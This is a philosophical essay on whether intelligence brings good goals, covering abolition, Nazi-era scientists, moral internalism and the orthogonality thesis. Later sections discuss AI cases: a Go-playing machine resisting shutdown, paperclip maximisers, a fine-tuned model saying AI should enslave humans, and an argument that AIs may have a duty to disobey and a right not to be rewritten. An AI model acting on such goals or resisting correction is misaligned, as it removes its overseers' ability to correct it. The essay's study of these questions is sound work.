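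In 1785 Thomas Clarkson entered a Cambridge essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, but what he read horrified him, and he spent much of his life campaigning against slavery. He had no stake in the question beforehand, so he is a good example of study leading someone to a new moral commitment.

Clarkson also collected facts. Defenders of the slave trade called it a training ground for sailors, and he used ships' records to show that the trade killed sailors in large numbers. Some witnesses told Parliament that captives were comfortable on the voyage. The abolitionists circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, with rows of people packed side by side. The diagram both corrected a false belief and stirred people's feelings, so historians can't easily tell which effect changed more minds.

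Nine of the twelve founders of the main abolition committee, formed in 1787, were Quakers, and William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, was an evangelical Christian. Religion gave the movement its organisers and its confidence. But slave owners read the same Bible, where a law in Exodus exempts a master from punishment if the slave he has beaten gets up after a day or two.

Historians have argued most about the role of self-interest in abolition. Eric Williams claimed in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when the West Indian colonies were losing their economic value. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Britain abolished it. More than 10,000 people in Manchester, a town that depended on cotton, had petitioned against the trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing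 it cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. Drescher's case is stronger, and it counts against Berenice's suggestion that people find principles when temptation is absent.

Enslaved people had an obvious interest in freedom, and their resistance also mattered. The revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, forced France to accept emancipation in the 1790s, though Napoleon restored slavery in other French colonies in 1802. A large rebellion in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last.

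In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah says that the arguments against slavery, duelling and Chinese foot-binding were familiar long before these practices ended. He thinks they ended when people came to see them as dishonourable. British workers resented slavery partly because it treated manual labour, their own livelihood, as degrading. National honour mattered too. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that after Britain lost its American colonies, opposing slavery became a way to show the nation's virtue.

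Appiah's explanation helps account for the 88-year delay, because an old argument can start to change behaviour once ignoring it becomes shameful. But honour also sustained duelling for centuries. Shame makes people act on whatever standard their society respects, so the arguments may have been needed to set that standard.

Abolition therefore supports only part of Huemer's argument. Reasons and evidence changed the minds of some people who lost a lot as a result, which is hard to explain if moral argument is only a cover for self-interest. Yet Thomas Jefferson, one of the most learned men of his age, wrote eloquently against slavery while keeping hundreds of slaves. The historical record would look much the same whether the abolitionists had discovered a moral truth or extended their sympathy to more people.

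### Great scientists and the Nazis

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the Second World War to argue that intelligence and good goals tend to go together. He concedes that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but says they were mostly mediocrities who resented better colleagues, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. He calls the war a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. The Allies had most of the great scientists, and he says the more moral side won partly because it attracted more intelligent people.

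Jordan, who helped create quantum mechanics, joined the Nazi party in 1933. Heisenberg never joined, and the Nazi press attacked him as a "white Jew", but he stayed in Germany and worked on its nuclear programme. In EPPC's *The Most Dangerous Possible German*, Valiunas (2018) writes that the most vexed question for Heisenberg's biographers is what he did to help or hinder the bomb. But Valiunas judges that Heisenberg chose his fate more freely than many others who served Hitler.

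Aaronson's list of exceptions is too short. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had won the Nobel Prize in Physics before they publicly praised Hitler in 1924, when this could do little for their careers. They resented Einstein, as Aaronson would expect, but they were not mediocrities when they did their prize-winning work. Oswald Teichmüller, one of the most original mathematicians of his generation, led a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures. The logician Gerhard Gentzen also joined the Nazi Party.

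Martin Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933, while he was rector of Freiburg University. Aaronson says Heidegger is just the sort of philosopher one would expect to become a Nazi, and that the Allies had all the philosophers who wrote clearly. But many philosophers rank him among the most important of the century, so this reply risks dismissing a counterexample because of a low opinion of Heidegger's work. Clear writers could also hold antisemitic views. Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic and died in 1925, wrote in his diary that Jews should lose their political rights.

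Eight of the fifteen officials at the 1942 Wannsee conference, which coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates, mostly in law. This is a problem for Aaronson's view that education has improved people's goals, though it doesn't refute his claim about great scientists. Another problem for that view is that when the psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested 21 of the leading defendants at Nuremberg, their IQ scores ranged from 106 to 143 and averaged about 128.

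These lists can't show whether intelligence made people more or less likely to support Hitler. Senior officials in any government tend to be educated and able, so the men at Wannsee and Nuremberg don't show that ability attracts people to Nazism. Aaronson's list is skewed the other way, because many of the scientists on it were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the Nazis would not have accepted their support. Enrico Fermi accepted a seat in Mussolini's academy in 1929 and left Italy in 1938, when new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Even among people who could choose, the Nazis never won more than 37 per cent of the vote in a free national election, so anyone could compile a long list of opponents from a common occupation such as baking.

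A fair test would compare more and less able people who were equally free to choose. The closest evidence concerns education, and it does not support Aaronson. Nazi students took control of the national student union in 1931, two years before Hitler came to power, and about 45 per cent of German doctors eventually joined the party, a far higher share than in the population as a whole. Many of the doctors may have joined to protect their careers. The side that won the war included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army and had its own brilliant physicists.

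## Whether knowing what is right makes an agent care, in people and in AI systems

Jefferson wrote against slavery but kept slaves. He may have felt guilty but cared more about other things, or he may have seen that slavery was wrong without minding very much. If everyone who recognises a wrong feels at least some pull against it, a very intelligent being that discovered moral truths would have some motive to act on them. But if someone can recognise a wrong and feel nothing, such a being could understand morality perfectly and ignore it.

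### Internalism and the amoralist

Judgement internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motivation to do it, though other desires may outweigh it. A shopper who is short of money can decide that factory farming is wrong and still buy factory-farmed chicken, but on this view he must be at least slightly reluctant. Externalists think he might not be reluctant at all. They agree that moral judgements usually come with motivation, but they attribute it to something separate from the judgement, such as sympathy or a wish to be a good person.

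Michael Smith argues for internalism by considering people who change their minds about what is right. Suppose Maya plans to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that it would be wrong to. If she is a good person, she will soon want to vote for the other party. Internalists can say that her new judgement brought the new motivation with it. Externalists have to say that she already wanted to do whatever is right, and that her new desire comes from that general one. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, because they care about their friends, or about animals, and not just about doing whatever turns out to be right. Externalists can reply that a good person cares about both.

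Externalists' main objection to internalism is the amoralist, who makes moral judgements as competently as anyone else but is unmoved by them. A professor might write excellent papers on famine relief, give his students sound advice, and never feel the slightest inclination to donate. Internalists usually accept that he could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to donate. Hare suggested that such people use "ought" as if in inverted commas, to mean what others call right. The two sides could therefore agree about everything the professor says, does and feels, and still disagree about whether he is making moral judgements.

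Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational. On this view, someone can know she ought to visit her mother but be too depressed to care. According to Dung, 41.18 per cent of metaethicists accept or lean towards internalism and 44.80 per cent towards externalism.

### What research on psychopathy shows

Psychopaths may be real amoralists. Psychologists use "psychopath" for people who lack empathy and remorse, manipulate others and often act on impulse. In 1995 James Blair asked ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in British secure hospitals about moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. The psychopaths did not distinguish the two in the way the other patients did. This result fits internalism, since it suggests that people who lack moral feeling also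 lack a full grasp of morality.

But the psychopaths tended to treat breaches of convention as moral wrongs, and a patient who hopes for release has a reason to condemn everything. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl addressed this problem by telling 109 prisoners in advance how many acts on a list were morally wrong. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores were no worse at picking out those acts, though some components of the score predicted worse answers. Maaike Cima and her colleagues had found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people do, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

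An internalist can reply that the prisoners were only reporting what other people call wrong. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine made a similar objection to the philosopher Adina Roskies, who had argued that some patients with damage to the front of the brain make normal moral judgements without the usual motivation. They said the evidence came mostly from hypothetical questions, so it didn't show that these patients ever thought "I ought to do this now" and felt no motivation to do it.

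These studies therefore leave the philosophical dispute open. But they suggest that a person can be good at identifying what others condemn and still have little motive to avoid it, which is worrying whether or not that ability counts as moral knowledge.

### The orthogonality thesis and its critics

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for a few exceptions, such as a machine that wanted above all to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

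The thesis is about what is possible, so it could be true even if nearly every intelligent machine turned out to be kind. That means we can't judge from it how worried to be. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) had already argued that we shouldn't count on intelligence to make machines kind.

In 2021 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the usual case for AI risk shifts between two senses of "intelligence". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, quotes their version of it:

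1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think the first premise concerns general intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking people do, while the second concerns only instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals. People think about ethics, so a machine that surpassed us in general intelligence should also be better at ethics. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine built to win at the board game Go. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing everyone is bad.

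Häggström replies that the machine could consider this idea without accepting it. If "bad" means "likely to reduce the number of Go games I win", the idea may be false, and intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs. If "bad" means something like "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world", the machine may agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because it cares only about Go.

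He accepts that such a machine could reflect on its final goal. But to compare that goal with another, it needs a standard, and the only one it has is the goal itself. If a paperclip maker considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be its current one. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker takes up ecosystem preservation, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

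This is a good answer to the charge of shifting between two senses, because a machine skilled enough at reaching its goals could also escape human control. But Häggström admits that his argument about reflection is somewhat circular. It assumes that a machine can have a final goal that no moral insight would change, and his opponents doubt this.

The philosopher Peter Railton objects on different grounds. He suggests, in a passage Dung quotes, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features may depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers might not be able to remove a machine's moral sense without damaging its ability to solve other problems. Railton doesn't say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, so he could accept Bostrom's thesis and still expect most superintelligent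 machines to be decent.

Dung gives much the same answer to all three critics. Bostrom's thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, not of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and always know what it morally ought to do. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to adopt a different goal, since doing so would normally mean fewer paperclips.

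People seem to change their final goals after reflection, though. A banker may decide at fifty that money isn't worth living for. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be more like the drives for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't remove. This comparison gives his argument little support, because hunger strikers refuse to eat on principle even though they still feel hungry.

His other answer is that machines may differ from people. Developers train most advanced AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns the most reward under a rule the developers chose. They can train a system to do very well under almost any rule, including a foolish one. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle around collecting points instead of playing the game as intended.

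Dung leaves open whether this holds for the ability to solve a wide range of real problems, which is much harder to train than skill at a video game. For example, if a system could acquire that ability only by learning to cooperate with people, its training would limit the goals it could end up with. His answer to Railton is also incomplete, because responding to morally relevant features may include being motivated by them. If systems learn this along with everything else, intelligent systems would tend to have good goals in practice. We would need evidence about real systems to know whether they do.

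### Adding realism to internalism

Häggström describes a combination of views that would defeat his own argument:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. If all three claims are true, even a machine built to make paperclips would eventually do what is right.

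The third claim is stronger than ordinary internalism. Jefferson might have felt the reluctance that internalists expect and kept his slaves anyway, and a paperclip-making AI could feel slightly reluctant and still kill everyone. Even the combination of realism and ordinary internalism is unusual among metaethicists. If their opinions on the two were independent, about 27 per cent would lean towards both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

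For the sake of argument, Dung accepts a strong internalism that makes no exception for people who are depressed or irrational. He then argues that it still wouldn't make a superintelligence moral:

1. Strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. It isn't a prediction about what an agent will want once it works out the right answer.
2. Strong internalists can therefore accept that someone might be brilliant at ethics and completely unmoved by it. They say only that he isn't making sincere moral judgements.
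3. They say this because he lacks the motivation, however intelligent he is.
4. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists should say that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong.
5. Strong internalism therefore doesn't rule out such a machine. It only changes what we call the machine's remark.

A defender of the Tall Order could answer that this machine doesn't *know* that killing is wrong, because knowing that would require sincerely judging killing to be wrong. The defender could add that a machine missing a truth that an intelligent agent can discover isn't really a superintelligence. But the machine could still outwit us, and it would be just as dangerous whatever we called it.

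But the argument relies on two different ideas of moral knowledge. If knowing right from wrong only means getting the answers right, intelligence may be enough, but strong internalism doesn't guarantee any motivation. If it also means caring about the answers, motivation is guaranteed, but intelligence may not be enough to produce the knowledge.

Dung's reply doesn't refute a stronger, Kantian view, that recognising a moral reason moves any rational agent because being moved by reasons is part of being rational. This view is about how rational minds work, not about the word "judgement". But its defenders would have to show that every superb planner is rational in this sense, and Street's coherent Caligula seems to be a good planner despite being morally monstrous.

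Even if the Tall Order were true, we would not necessarily be safe. If morality required agents to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom has discussed a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and nearly all the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure. Häggström also mentions Stuart Armstrong's suggestion of a possibility between the two extremes, in which machines that revise their goals end up with one of a limited number of stable goals.

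### Two recent arguments for moral convergence

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that AI systems might come to share our values without anyone forcing them to. If there are moral truths, a machine has a decent chance of discovering the same ones we do, just as it would prove the same theorems. If there are none, it might still adopt similar norms, because agents who need each other do better with rules against killing. She compares this to the way sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies.

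A machine that could rewrite itself might delete any such norms. Sekatskaya responds by imagining a pill that would stop us caring about babies and perhaps make us enjoy killing them. We would refuse it, even for a reward, because we care about babies now. She thinks a machine that truly identified with humane values would refuse to delete them for the same reason.

This seems right, but Häggström's paperclip maker would also refuse a pill that made it care about babies. The example explains why a machine with good values would keep them, but not why it would have them. Sekatskaya's conditions are also demanding, since the machine would need the freedom to develop its own character and a legal right not to be rewritten without its consent. The evolutionary route works only if cooperation keeps benefiting both sides, and a superintelligence might not need us. Sekatskaya accepts that a machine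 that discovered moral truths might find our values mistaken, and would then have a duty to disobey us.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn to continue text by training on billions of human documents, so they absorb our values along with our knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not write "OK". If someone asks it to design a paperclip factory, it won't propose human flesh as a raw material.

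Heylighen also argues that intelligence can't work without values. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, far too many to examine. The real world offers even more options, so an agent needs values to decide which ones are worth considering.

But these values needn't be moral ones. Chess programs are very good at ignoring pointless moves, yet they have no moral values. The values a language model absorbs also depend on what people have written. A model trained on everything in print in 1750 would probably have treated slavery as normal.

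### Tests of AI systems

Language models already seem to understand morality fairly well. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites this as a reason not to assume that a superintelligence would understand it only crudely. Researchers have also tested whether larger or more capable models give better moral answers, and the results depend on how they define "better".

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of language models on the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people around the world made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as age, number of people and whether someone is crossing illegally. Larger models' preferences were closer to the human average. The distance typically fell by about 21 per cent with each tenfold increase in model size,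 so on this trend, halving it would require a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to the human average, especially among smaller models.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), however, scored models' explanations using Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning and found very little difference between large and small models. This may be because even small models have learned to talk about dignity and rights. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices, much as a person might appeal to principle while acting selfishly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found similar gaps between models' abstract principles and their judgements about particular cases, and also found that models adapt their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity.

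If intelligence led to moral truth, we might expect more capable models to have more similar values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. More capable models had more similar preferences. Their preferences were also more consistent, and the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in less than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers checked.

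However, the researchers think this similarity probably comes from overlapping training data. They also found that some models valued AI systems above human beings, and few people would consider that progress towards moral truth. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to reflect the values of a citizens' assembly, its political biases shrank, so developers can change a model's values without first making it more intelligent.

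Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. He gave models a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory and compared their answers with those of a representative human sample. The models differed from the sample and from each other, and more capable models differed more. The two studies used different questions and models, so their results don't directly conflict. But if greater intelligence generally made values converge, both studies should have found convergence.

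Even when larger models match people better, size may not be the reason. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, attribute the match largely to safety training, in which developers teach a model to behave acceptably. Takemoto mostly tested models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, so his results can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

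Retraining can also make a capable model behave worse. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues retrained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and didn't know about. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

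This is a problem for anyone who expects a capable model's good values to be stable. It also gives Railton some support, though not the kind he wanted, because learning one kind of bad behaviour seems to have led to others. The experiment does not show that bad behaviour made the model much less capable, which we would expect if moral and general abilities depended closely on each other.

Some philosophers would say that none of this is evidence about what AI systems themselves value. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes the ethics that designers train into a system from the system's own ethics. To have its own, a system would need to work out moral principles for itself, intend to follow them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu thinks current language models can't do this. If Lu is right, their answers are better evidence about their designers and training data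 than about what an independent reasoner would conclude.

### Why agreement with people is not moral truth

Most of these tests compare models with people, and people can be wrong. In the original Moral Machine data, people tended to spare executives over homeless people. A model that learned to do the same would score better on Takemoto's measure, but few of us would say its moral judgement had improved. Takemoto says these dilemmas have no objectively correct answers, and uses the human average because it captures what people prefer.

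The same problem affects training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Sekatskaya points out that the raters are usually not experts in ethics and may reward an answer for sounding confident or being neatly formatted. *Bounded Morality* (2026) argues that human moral judgement reflects our limited capacity to think problems through, so a system that imitates it may copy those limits.

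In the earlier illustration, the true weight of a pig's suffering was 60, but people's answers were scattered around 30. A model trained on thousands of those answers would produce answers close to 30. It would be more consistent than any single rater, because the random errors would mostly cancel out, but it would keep the bias that the raters shared. It would do very well if we tested it against other people's answers.

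Developers could instead train a model to follow the best moral arguments, but somebody would have to decide which arguments were best. Agreement with people isn't evidence that a machine has found out what is right, but it may still be a sensible practical aim, since a machine that shares our ordinary objections to killing is safer than one that doesn't.

### Whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence

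Many people seem to expect intelligent machines to be good. In nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that participants expected more intelligent systems to be more moral. In most of the studies, participants read about an AI system, or in some cases a man, with high or low intelligence, or about a breakthrough that suddenly made the system far more intelligent. They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the system or man to be.

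This could have meant only that participants expected an intelligent machine to know more about morality, which would be reasonable. In three of the studies, Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harming them. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals were. Participants expected intelligence to raise both, but competence more than motivation. In one study, in which either an AI or a man suddenly became more intelligent, participants expected the AI's moral motivation to rise about twice as much as the man's.

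Some of this may be less naive than it looks. In that study the agent began with very low intelligence, and a machine that can't understand harm can hardly care about avoiding it. Participants also had little other information, and may have assumed that a company able to build a brilliant machine would have made it safe.

In the last study, participants expected greater intelligence to make an AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. How much they expected its trustworthiness to rise depended more on its expected motivation than on its competence. People therefore seem to recognize that an AI's motivation matters more than its knowledge of ethics, but they treat its intelligence as evidence of its motivation.

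Myers and Everett accept that this clue may be fairly reliable for now, because developers give their most capable models a lot of safety training. They worry that competition could lead a company to spend less on that training, or that someone could release a powerful model without any, and people would trust it because it was clever.
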